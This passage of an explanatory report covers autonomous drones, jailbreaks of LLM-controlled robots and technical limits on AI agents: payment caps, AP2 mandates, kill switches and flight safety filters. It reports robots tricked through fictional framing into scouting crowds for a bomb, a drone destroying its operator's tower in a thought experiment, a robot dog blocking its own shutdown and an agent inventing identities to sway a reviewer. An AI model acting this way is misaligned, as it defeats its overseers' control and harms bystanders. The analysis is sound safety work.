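| Large model that writes out its reasoning | 5 seconds | 100 metres |
| Person who has to study the video first | 15 seconds | 300 metres |

A person who needs 15 seconds can supervise the route but not the last moments before impact.

Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. A trading agent that loses power makes no more trades, though it may leave its principal with a bad position. A quadcopter that loses power falls on anyone below, and a robot that goes limp while lifting a patient drops the patient. The designer has to work out beforehand how to stop the machine safely in each situation.

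A trading agent receives a price as a number, whereas a drone has to work out from an image what an object is and where it is. An error in identifying the object can cause an error in locating it. Scaleout's drone has no depth sensor, so it estimates distance from how large a known type of object appears. If it mistakes a car for a truck twice as tall, it will estimate that the car is twice as far away as it really is.

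Good results on a test range may also be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Suppose a program recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones.

| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct detections | False detections | Share of detections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Town | 2 | 500 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |

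The program is equally accurate in both places, but in the town most of the vehicles it would attack are civilian. In practice its accuracy would probably drop too. Scaleout reports that heavy fog made detection harder for its models, and warns that camouflage and new types of target make a fixed model less reliable over time.

### When the radio link fails

A trading agent can't place orders without an internet connection, so cutting the connection is a crude way to stop it. A drone that carries its own computer and battery can keep going without a connection, but it can no longer receive a command to stop. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the drone will do if the connection fails.

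| What the drone does without a link | What the operator can still do | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Returns home or lands | Nothing, but the attack is off | Can end any mission |
| Circles and waits | Resume control if the link comes back | Can delay the mission until the battery runs low |
| Finishes the mission | Nothing, and the attack goes ahead | Little |

The third option appeals to an army whose enemy jams its signals every day. It is also the worst for oversight, because the operator can't act on anything she learns after the link fails. If a school bus pulls up beside the target, she may see it on another drone's camera and still be unable to call off the attack.

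In Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment, the drone destroyed a communications tower to stop its operator from interfering. A drone designed to finish its mission when the enemy jams it leaves its operator just as powerless, without having to resist anyone.

A drone faces a similar choice when its satellite positioning is jammed. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* quotes a description of a system that can work out its position from landmarks such as crossroads, then "somewhat" decide for itself whether to return home or fly on through the jamming.

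### Scout AI's test in California

In a closed test in central California, Scout AI used language models to direct a ground vehicle and several drones. Its software, Fury, received a written command. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) turned the command into a plan and passed parts of it to smaller models on the vehicle and the drones. These had about 10 billion parameters each and sent instructions to the steering and flight controls. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, which headed for an unarmed truck. One drone blew up the truck.

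Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, writes that the system did this without human intervention in real time. Scout AI (2026) describes what appears to be the same demonstration more cautiously, saying that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before acting and that a human operator supervises the mission. Both accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan but nobody confirmed the final strike.

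Approving a plan gives a commander less control than approving a strike. Scout AI says Fury adjusts the plan as the situation changes and redirects the other machines once one drone identifies the target. A commander who approves a plan to attack a truck doesn't know which object the drone will identify as that truck.

Scout AI also says that Fury enforces limits on timing and on what each machine is authorized to do, but a model that misreads an order might misread its limits too.

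Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told reporters that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably. One successful attack on a test truck is weak evidence of reliability, because it doesn't show whether the drones would have avoided attacking the wrong truck. Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before deployment.

### The Swedish test

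In January 2026, a drone in Sweden went further and chose among several possible targets. It belonged to the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition programme (ALMA) of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and Scaleout supplied the AI. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

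People had set the drone's mission and parameters beforehand, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot with a working connection stood by throughout but never took over. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds and finished in under 320, so the pilot had up to two minutes to intervene after the search. That may be enough for someone watching one drone, but not for someone who needs 30 seconds to check each of ten drones attacking at once.

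The test showed that the drone could complete its mission without using the connection. Because the connection stayed up, the test couldn't show what would happen if the drone chose wrongly while nobody could reach it. Tom's Hardware notes that NATO has not officially ordered the system and that it has not been used in combat.

In a test that Tom's Hardware treats as separate from ALMA, Scaleout used a weighted formula to score the objects a drone detected against criteria set for the mission. If a higher-scoring object came into view during the flight, the drone could switch targets without asking an operator.

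A sensible-looking formula can lead to a bad choice of target. Suppose a drone attacks the object with the highest score, which is the target's military value multiplied by the program's confidence that it has identified the target correctly. A possible missile launcher worth 10 points scores 4 at 40% confidence, while a radar vehicle worth 3 points scores 2.85 at 95%. The drone attacks the first object, even though it is probably something else.

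Requiring a minimum confidence of, say, 90% would prevent that attack, though a program can be confident and wrong. Limits set in advance can't replace a person who sees something the planners didn't expect.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian experts believe no operator was controlling the drone, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. The drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone in this strike was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

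The drone carried a small Nvidia computer. The experts could read its contents because they weren't encrypted. They found images of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the program would attack. They think people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and the software then chose the exact target, for instance a propane tank.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall rather than a propane tank, and exploded near people sheltering below. People had ordered the attack, but the immediate cause of the deaths was a flying error on the way to the target. A human pilot might have hit the same wall, or might have seen the building in time, but the Russian operators had no way to steer the drone or call it back.

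This account calls for caution. The findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia, and according to Gizmodo the Russian authorities haven't publicly acknowledged the incident. The reporters saw wreckage from two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its own, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The evidence that nobody was steering is also stronger than the evidence about the target, because code can show what a program would attack but not which object it had selected on that flight.

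Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Autonomous drones had probably killed people before. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with orders to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died. Since the 1990s, Israel has had a weapon that finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself, but radar transmitters are much easier to distinguish from civilian objects than propane tanks are.

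Zaporizhzhia has since put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around its propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting may well protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise a tank can't get instructions from a person, and it might target another object nearby.

### What fits on a drone

The most autonomous of these three systems apparently relied on a small recognition program, while the largest model worked under a commander who approved its plan. Hardware partly explains this. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes of memory. More memory and computing power require a heavier, more expensive chip that drains the battery faster.

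*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that general-purpose systems can't yet match human drone operators. Small models react quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions a battlefield requires. Large models can assess complicated situations, but they are too slow for many flying tasks and haven't proved reliable in changing conditions.

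A drone can also use a large model that runs elsewhere, but then it depends on a link that an enemy can jam. An army that wants cheap drones to work without a link therefore has to accept narrower abilities. Ukraine's drone industry has also chosen to train small models on small datasets, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. This is bad for bystanders because the drones that nobody can correct are also the least able to notice that something is wrong.

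GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's best models won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years, assuming that current hardware limits and efficiency trends continue. They would then also have to become fast enough and good enough at flying. In the meantime, GovAI expects armies to use less reliable systems, especially where no civilians or friendly forces are present. Zaporizhzhia is a city, so the people who launched that drone evidently used it where civilians were present, without waiting for more capable systems.

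More capable models might prevent some deaths, for example by recognising people sheltering next to a wall. They would also bring the problems of language models into weapons. An instruction to succeed at all costs would have little effect on a propane-tank detector, but some language models break rules or interfere with a shutdown to finish a task. Instructing a model to give shutdown priority can't help if it never receives the order to shut down.

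### Robots that follow written instructions

Civilian robots increasingly run on the same kind of model as chatbots, so people can try to trick them with words. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes experiments in which Barez, an Oxford researcher, and colleagues in the US manipulated a range of robots using only text. Barez reports that the robots easily rejected openly malicious orders, such as hitting a person, but that their safeguards failed when the researchers presented a harmful request as fiction. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put an explosive device.

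The dog only had to find the crowds, so the trial shows that the model would help with an attack, but not that it would hurt someone itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes other research in which an automated attack called RoboPAIR got robots to block emergency exits and deliberately collide with people.

The survey also covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Jones and colleagues found that attacks through the text could make commonly used ones produce any movement available to them, and that the effects often lasted over many steps. A robot may keep acting after such an attack succeeds, whereas a person can still ignore a bad answer from a chatbot.

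Chatbot safeguards don't suit robots well because the same movement can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the situation. Barez gives the example of a kettle of boiling water, which tilts the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots need several layers of safeguards that take the situation into account.

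*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes action safety (respecting physical limits) from decision safety (choosing an action that suits the context). It also requires robots to respect people's intentions and norms. *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that existing methods handle action safety well, mostly regardless of which model controls the robot, while decision safety is a new problem. For example, a force limit can keep a robot from crushing a hand but not from putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

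Researchers have begun to build tests and safeguards for this. *HazardArena* (2026) is a benchmark for vision-language-action models that tests semantic safety, which depends on what an action means in its context. *RoboSafe* (2025) presents a safeguard that checks each action a robot proposes against what the robot observes and has done so far. The check doesn't rely on the prompt, so a misleading prompt should influence it less. Against role-play attacks, the safeguard cut the average score for harmful instructions getting through to 5.22%, far lower than with the other defences tested.

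A success rate of 5.22% is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, twenty of them would succeed at least once about 66% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a safeguard that blocks one version of a request may block similar ones too. Still, a care home would want more dependable protection for residents near a robot's arm. Barez recommends zones around people that the arm physically can't enter and an emergency brake that works even if the AI fails.

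### Error, misuse or a goal of its own?

A machine makes an error when it causes a result that neither its orders nor its objective called for. A person misuses a machine by deliberately using it to cause harm. In a third case, the machine pursues its own objective against its operator, causing harm that serves that objective and that the operator would stop if she could.

| Case | What happened | Which of the three |
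|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia | People sent a drone to attack a petrol station, and it hit a wall on the way | A deliberate attack, then an error |
| Bakhmut | Quadcopters attacked what they encountered, as instructed | None of the three, since they followed their orders |
| Robots in the Oxford-linked study | Researchers tricked the models with text | Misuse, staged by researchers |
| Palisade's robot dog | The model sometimes prevented its own shutdown | Closest to the third case, but in a laboratory |

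None of these cases involved a machine injuring someone because it was working against its operator. Even the robot dog was probably trying to finish its assigned patrol. But today's armed drones are weak evidence about what more capable agents would do in their place, because a program that recognises propane tanks has no model of its operator and so can't set out to deceive her.

The three can also look alike from the ground. A drone that flies on because it never received an order to stop behaves just like one that received the order and ignored it. To tell them apart, investigators need a record of which orders arrived and how the software responded, but a drone that explodes usually destroys its records. The drones in Zaporizhzhia were an easier case because they had no antenna, so they couldn't have received or disobeyed an order. Investigators could read their code only because it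 wasn't encrypted.

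## Which technical limits hold when the agent's goal is wrong?

The drones found in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could correct them after launch. A limit on such a machine has to be on board from the start and separate from the software that picks the target. An agent with a bank account also needs a separate limit, because correcting its objective helps only with the flaws its developer has found. A bank's server that rejects every payment above £2,000 will do so whether the agent is making an error, gaming its score or lying.

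Technical limits cap the damage an agent can do but don't improve its goal. They have worked well in Google's data centres and on an AI-flown fighter jet, where a simpler system stood ready to take over from the AI. They are weaker when harm builds up from many permitted actions, or when they depend on a person who has stopped reading the approval requests.

### Limits on an agent's money

Suppose a company with £500,000 in its main account has an agent pay its suppliers. The agent pays about 20 invoices a day, averaging £400 each. Its score is the share of invoices it pays on time, so it gains nothing by questioning a suspicious one.

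The company gives the agent a separate account containing £20,000. The bank rejects any payment above £2,000 and stops paying once the day's total reaches £10,000. If the agent starts paying fraudulent invoices, an employee who checks the account every evening will discover the problem before the company loses more than £10,000. The limits also delay some genuine payments, since an invoice for £3,000 must wait for a person.

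| Limit | Who enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Bank | The agent gives bad advice and the user follows it |
| Separate funded account | Bank or broker | The agent loses everything in the account |
| Cap on each payment | Bank or card issuer | The agent makes many smaller payments |
| Cap on the daily total | Bank or card issuer | The agent loses that amount every day until somebody notices |
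| Approval by a second party | Bank or payment platform | The approver misses a bad request |
| Signed mandate | Shop and payment companies | The purchase meets the written conditions but is useless |

A cap written only in the agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than £2,000", works only if the agent obeys it. A commentary in SC Media warns brokers about the related mistake of showing an order limit on the customer's screen without having the server reject orders that exceed it. A similar gap let the gym assistant cancel a stranger's place.

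The agent also needs its own login. If it uses the customer's password, the bank can't tell the agent from the customer and so can't give the agent a lower limit.

According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, Visa requires platforms that offer agent payments to enforce limits matching what the user delegated. The briefing advises platforms to specify amounts, merchants and times, and to ask for confirmation when a merchant or amount is unusual. It also recommends that when a user withdraws the agent's authority, the change should take effect before the next transaction.

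### A purchase under AP2

A mandate is a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy, pay or trade. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to give shops and payment companies such a record. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version, from April 2026. According to AP2's introduction, existing payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy".

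Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, divide a purchase into nine steps if the customer is present. Suppose she wants running shoes:

1. She tells her shopping agent what she is looking for.
2. The agent contacts a shop and fills a cart.
3. The shop signs the final checkout, which lists the shoes and the price. A cryptographic hash of this document serves as its fingerprint and changes if anybody alters it.
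4. The agent asks a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, how she can pay, and picks one of the options.
5. The agent drafts two mandates, a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money.
6. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs without a language model, shows her both mandates. If she agrees, the system signs them, and both contain the fingerprint of the checkout.
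7. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
8. The agent gives the Checkout Mandate and the token to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and asks its payment processor to collect the money.
9. The processor settles the payment, and the agent gets a receipt for the purchase and another for the payment.

If the price rises from $110 to $210 after the customer has agreed, the new checkout has a different fingerprint and the purchase fails. AP2 requires each company to run its checks in deterministic code, even if it uses a language model to communicate with agents.

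The customer can also let the agent buy the shoes while she is away. She then approves open mandates, which name the agent's own digital key and set conditions such as a maximum price of $120. Once the agent finds suitable shoes, it signs the final mandates itself, and the shop and the credential provider check them against her conditions. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent to reuse them unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, since one budget could otherwise pay for several pairs of shoes. This rule applies to the agent, so it protects her only if the companies also track what her mandates have already paid for.

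However, a valid mandate doesn't prove that the customer wanted the purchase. The Mondaq briefing describes an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified, with one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures also don't ensure that a transaction reflects what the user intended if someone distorted the agent's information before the mandate was signed. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so there is no record yet of how the protocol performs with real customers.

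### Checks and halts in markets

A broker can check each order before sending it to an exchange. Typical checks reject orders that are too large, too far from the last price or likely to be duplicates. If a share last traded at $100 and the limit is a 5% deviation, the broker will reject an agent's bid of $150 without needing to know why the agent made it.

Choosing what to check is harder. Knight Capital made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. A large trading firm may be that busy on an ordinary day, so a speed limit might not have caught the fault. But the trades came from only 212 customer orders, and a program that compared the number of trades with the number of orders would have detected the problem within seconds. Checks on single orders also work poorly against spoofing, where each order looks normal and only the pattern is misleading.

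A kill switch is a control outside the agent that stops all its actions at once. For a trading agent, the broker could cancel its open orders and refuse new ones. The switch should be out of the agent's reach, unlike the shutdown button of Palisade's robot dog. Withdrawing the agent's access at the broker is therefore safer than telling its own program to quit.

Trading halts apply to every trader, including agents that no broker has identified. In the US, share trading normally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The 7% limit paused the market four times in March 2020. A pause gives people time to find out whether bad news or a faulty program is driving prices down.

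Badly chosen limits can speed up a fall, though. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the second limit. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

### A backup controller for machines

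Runtime assurance uses a simple, separately checked controller that takes over when the main controller is about to take the system out of a safe region. In the best-known version, the Simplex design, the main controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. The backup does something much simpler, such as returning an aircraft to level flight, and a monitor switches between them.

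Engineers then need to verify only the backup and the monitor. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. For example, if an aircraft needs 300 metres to pull out of a dive, the monitor has to switch before the aircraft is less than 300 metres above the ground.

Fighter jets already use this idea to protect human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls it up. The F-16's collision avoidance system has saved lives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

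### How fast may a drone approach a fence?

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a machine must not cross. A control barrier function turns it into a safety measure h, which is positive on the permitted side and zero at the fence. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, give the general condition. In its simplest form it is

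$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a constant that the designer chooses. If h is the distance to the fence and α is 0.5 per second, a drone may approach at up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres away, and at up to 2 when it is 4 metres away. A drone that starts 20 metres away and always approaches at the maximum permitted speed never crosses the fence. It is about 7 metres away after two seconds and 13 centimetres away after ten.

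A safety filter applies this condition to every command. If the AI commands 8 metres per second towards the fence from 20 metres away, the filter does nothing. At 10 metres, it reduces the speed to 5 metres per second. It changes the command as little as possible, so the drone can still fly along the fence at full speed.

This calculation ignores braking. A real drone can't change its speed instantly, and one that can slow down by only 2 metres per second every second needs the following distances to stop:

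| Distance to the fence | Speed the rule permits | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 10 m/s | 25 metres |
| 16 metres | 8 m/s | 16 metres |
| 4 metres | 2 m/s | 1 metre |

At 20 metres from the fence, the rule allows a speed at which this drone will cross it by 5 metres, whatever the drone does next. Molnar and colleagues build barrier functions that account for how an aircraft accelerates and turns. They acknowledge that simply capping commands at the aircraft's limits loses the formal guarantee. They tested their controllers only in simulation.

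Another approach is to check whether the backup manoeuvre would still work if it began now. For this drone the manoeuvre is full braking, which works at up to 8.9 metres per second from 20 metres away and up to 4 metres per second from 4 metres away. Singletary and colleagues used a filter based on this idea to stop a quadcopter flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a geofence.

### Google's cooling system

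Google's data centres are one of the longer-running examples of AI controlling heavy equipment. From 2016 an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to adopt them. MIT Technology Review (2018) reported energy savings of around 40%. But staff found the recommendations too laborious to carry out (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*), so the company let the AI control the cooling directly.

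An AI that only wanted to save energy would do best by turning the cooling off. Google's system minimises energy use within safety constraints instead, and it chooses new settings in a loop:

1. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discards actions that it has little confidence in or that break a list of constraints written by the operators.
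4. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again against its own constraints.

If Google's cooling AI breaks a safety constraint, the system switches to a neutral state. Staff can also turn the AI off at any time, and the cooling then runs on conventional rules. Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google deliberately confined the AI to a narrow range of settings, and Gamble and Gao accept that this limits the savings. They don't report how often the safeguards were triggered.

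DeepMind and Google then tested a similar system in two commercial facilities. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% compared with the usual rules. The researchers could guarantee limits on the AI's settings, such as the target temperature of the chilled water, but not on later sensor readings, because the AI had to predict those. Only the building's control system, which could change an unsafe action before it reached the equipment, was independent of the AI's predictions.

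*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* notes that the evidence from commercial buildings consists of two field trials, not a lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning. Whether a system uses reinforcement learning matters little for the safeguards, which would work the same way with any method of choosing settings.

### An AI pilot in a fighter jet

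The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight controls. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, began letting AI programs fly it. They left its system of "safety trips" unchanged. The Air Current reports that this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the AI, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

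The AI needed such protection. It had won all five simulated dogfights against human pilots, but Defense News (2024) notes that it had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Its objective was to win, and the simulator didn't penalise manoeuvres that would tear off a wing. The team added those rules before the first real flight.

In September 2023 the AI flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these fights, but automatic safety trips may still have occurred. The results of the fights are classified.

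The trips also sped up the research. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, engineers could change an AI program after a flight and fly the new version within hours without raising new safety problems. The programme has kept expanding. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that an AI using live infrared data completed 27 intercepts over eight flights in April 2026, and DARPA (2026) describes AI flying another converted F-16 in July.

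The dogfights don't show how well the limits would contain an AI that kept trying to break them, because this one had learned to respect them. A separate test on the X-62A in September 2024 came closer, with a human pilot playing the troublemaker. Singletary and colleagues installed Guardrails, a filter that mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

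The margin h measures how close the aircraft is to the point where its backup manoeuvre would no longer keep it within its limits, and β sets how sharply the filter reacts as that margin shrinks. If β is 0.5, the backup supplies 5% of the command at a margin of 6, 37% at a margin of 2 and all of it at 0. The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, because an aircraft can't stop at a fence.

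The pilot had instructions to fly at the geofence, push through the altitude limits and pull harder than the filter allowed. Guardrails passed all 14 tests. The filter only processes commands, so its calculation is the same whether they come from a person or an AI. But with only 14 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, even if every test had been equally demanding. An AI might also issue combinations of commands that no pilot would think of.

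### When the model of the machine is wrong

A filter can only be as accurate as its model of the machine. In the Guardrails tests, the measured g-force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the filter's simplified model didn't fully capture how the aircraft responds to a command. The team counted these tests as passes, and the overshoots were harmless. DARPA (2023) also found some differences between simulation and the AI's first real flights, but no major problems.

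Small errors can matter more near a fence. Suppose a drone's filter assumes that it can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, but with a heavy load it manages only 1.5. If it starts braking 20 metres from the fence at the 8.9 metres per second the filter permits, it will stop almost 7 metres beyond the fence. The designer can allow for this by placing the fence 7 metres further in, but only if she knows how large the error might be. Jamming is harder to allow for, because an error in the drone's estimated position also causes an error in its estimated distance from the fence.

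Another reason for caution is that test conditions can be easier than real use. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control (2022)* analyses the safety of a planned flight test in which a neural network controls the aircraft. The aircraft would fly only by day, in scenarios planned in advance and without an adversary, and a drone in a war could not rely on any of these conditions.

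### Harm within the limits

An agent can do a lot of damage without breaking any rule. Suppose a trading agent may use only the $10,000 in its account, and each round of buying and reselling shares costs 0.1%. If the agent trades its whole balance this way 100 times in a day, it loses about 9.5% of its money, though no single trade looks wrong. A cap on the size of trades won't help. A rule that pauses the agent after a loss of 5% would stop it after about 50 rounds.

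A geofence can keep an armed drone away from a village, but it does not determine which vehicle the drone attacks inside the permitted area.

Limits on individual agents also don't restrict what many agents do together. If the agents in Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts each bought $500 of the same small company's shares on the same morning, they would spend $75 million in total without any agent exceeding a cap. Robinhood could add up its own customers' orders, but not those of other brokers' customers.

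*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can control the whole system. When agents from different organisations interact, some failures are outside any single organisation's control and have to be addressed through shared rules or public infrastructure. Trading halts are an example, but they start after prices have begun to fall.

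### When the limit is a person

An agent that can't take an action itself may persuade a person to take it. SC Media reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety tests of agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. None of the actions caused real harm.

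AP2's trusted surface prevents the agent from showing the customer one price and charging another, because ordinary code displays the mandate. But the agent can still give her a false reason to buy.

Even when every request is described honestly, an approver can miss a harmful one if there are too many to read carefully. Reading 200 requests a day for 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes, and an approver who has found nothing wrong for months will probably start to skim. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can be overloaded faster than people can intervene. If only the five largest or most unusual requests need approval, reading them takes a little over a minute, but the bank's caps then have to limit the damage from the other 195.

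Using a second AI as the approver saves time, but the second AI may share the first one's weaknesses. At the Wall Street Journal's kiosk, a supervising agent accepted forged documents, and in Potter's experiments, language models inflated the scores of agents they were evaluating. A fixed cap is a useful addition to a human or AI approver because persuasion can't change it.

### Stopping halfway

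Google's cooling system can hand control to conventional rules, and the X-62A can hand control to a safety pilot. An agent that trades or pays often has no such fallback. For example, a trading agent might hold $100,000 of shares and a matching bet that the market will fall, so that losses on one roughly cancel gains on the other. If the agent decides to close both, and a kill switch stops it after it has closed the bet but before it has sold the shares, a 5% fall in the market costs its principal $5,000.

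The broker could design the switch in other ways, but each has its own danger. A switch that cancels every open order also cancels any order meant to sell the shares automatically when they fall too far. A switch that sells everything at once may do so at the worst moment and add to a chain of forced sales. Knight Capital had this problem when its system finally stopped, because the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions and had to get rid of them at a loss.

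A professional trading firm can have somebody on duty to take over a position, but a Robinhood customer may be asleep when her agent reaches a limit. She or the broker therefore has to decide beforehand whether to keep the shares or sell them.

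## Who is responsible, and which rules apply?

If an unsupervised agent loses a customer's money, the customer will probably bear the loss. US payment law protects people well against thieves who steal their passwords, but much less against helpers they gave the passwords to. Brokers' terms also leave the risk with the customer. The rules for automated trading apply to firms. Laws against spoofing and price-fixing often require intent or an agreement, which may not exist if an agent works out the strategy by itself. Civilian robots are subject to detailed safety rules, but armed drones mostly fall under the law of war and each country's own policy.

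### A payment of $10,000 to the wrong company

Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to her bank account and asks it to pay her builder $10,000. The agent pays another company with a similar name, which refuses to return the money.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its detailed rules, Regulation E, cover most electronic payments from US consumers' accounts. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. In that case, the most she can lose on a debit card is typically $500 if she tells the bank in time, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave the password to, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's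 instructions. A legal briefing on Mondaq applies this exclusion to AI agents as well as people. On that reading, she would lose the full $10,000.

It therefore matters how the agent got the password. If a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it to a fake agent, the transfer is unauthorised, and her carelessness doesn't count against her. The same is true if a hacker stole the password from the agent's provider. Prompt injection, in which a fraudster hides instructions in a web page or email and a genuine agent follows them, is a harder case because the customer gave the agent her password but the fraudster caused the payment. The CFPB's examples don't cover this.

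The result also depends on how the agent pays.

| Payment method | Main US law | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer or debit card | Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E | The customer, because she gave the agent access |
| Credit card | Truth in Lending Act, Regulation Z | The merchant, if the customer successfully disputes what she received, and otherwise the customer |
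| Wire transfer or business payment | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The customer, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |

A credit card payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes payments made by an agent that misunderstood its task. But the customer can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then pays. According to the briefing on Mondaq, customers who simply dislike what their agent chose will be tempted to dispute the purchase on these grounds.

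Wire transfers give customers the least protection. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm's edition of that briefing, explains that a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if she never authorised it.

She could still make a claim against the company that provides the agent. No statute settles that dispute, so a court would look at what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it and the available records. If she gave the builder's account number and the agent used another, she would have a strong argument that it exceeded its authority. But if she gave only a name that two companies share, the provider could reply that the agent did what she asked.

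Under UK law, a bank normally has to authenticate the payer and make her aware of the amount and the recipient, but an agent may choose both after she has logged off. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that the payer could authorise the agent at the start or put trusted merchants on a list. It found no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

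### The terms that companies have added

Visa and Mastercard issued rules or guidance for agents in 2026. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction and keep records of each transaction. Goodwin notes that following the network's rules probably protects a company from the network's fines, but not from a claim by its own customer.

The card networks also promise that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised transactions. It's unclear whether this protects a customer whose authorised agent made a bad choice. If she disputes the charge, the merchant has to show that she approved it, even though she may never have seen the purchase. A signed mandate could provide that evidence.

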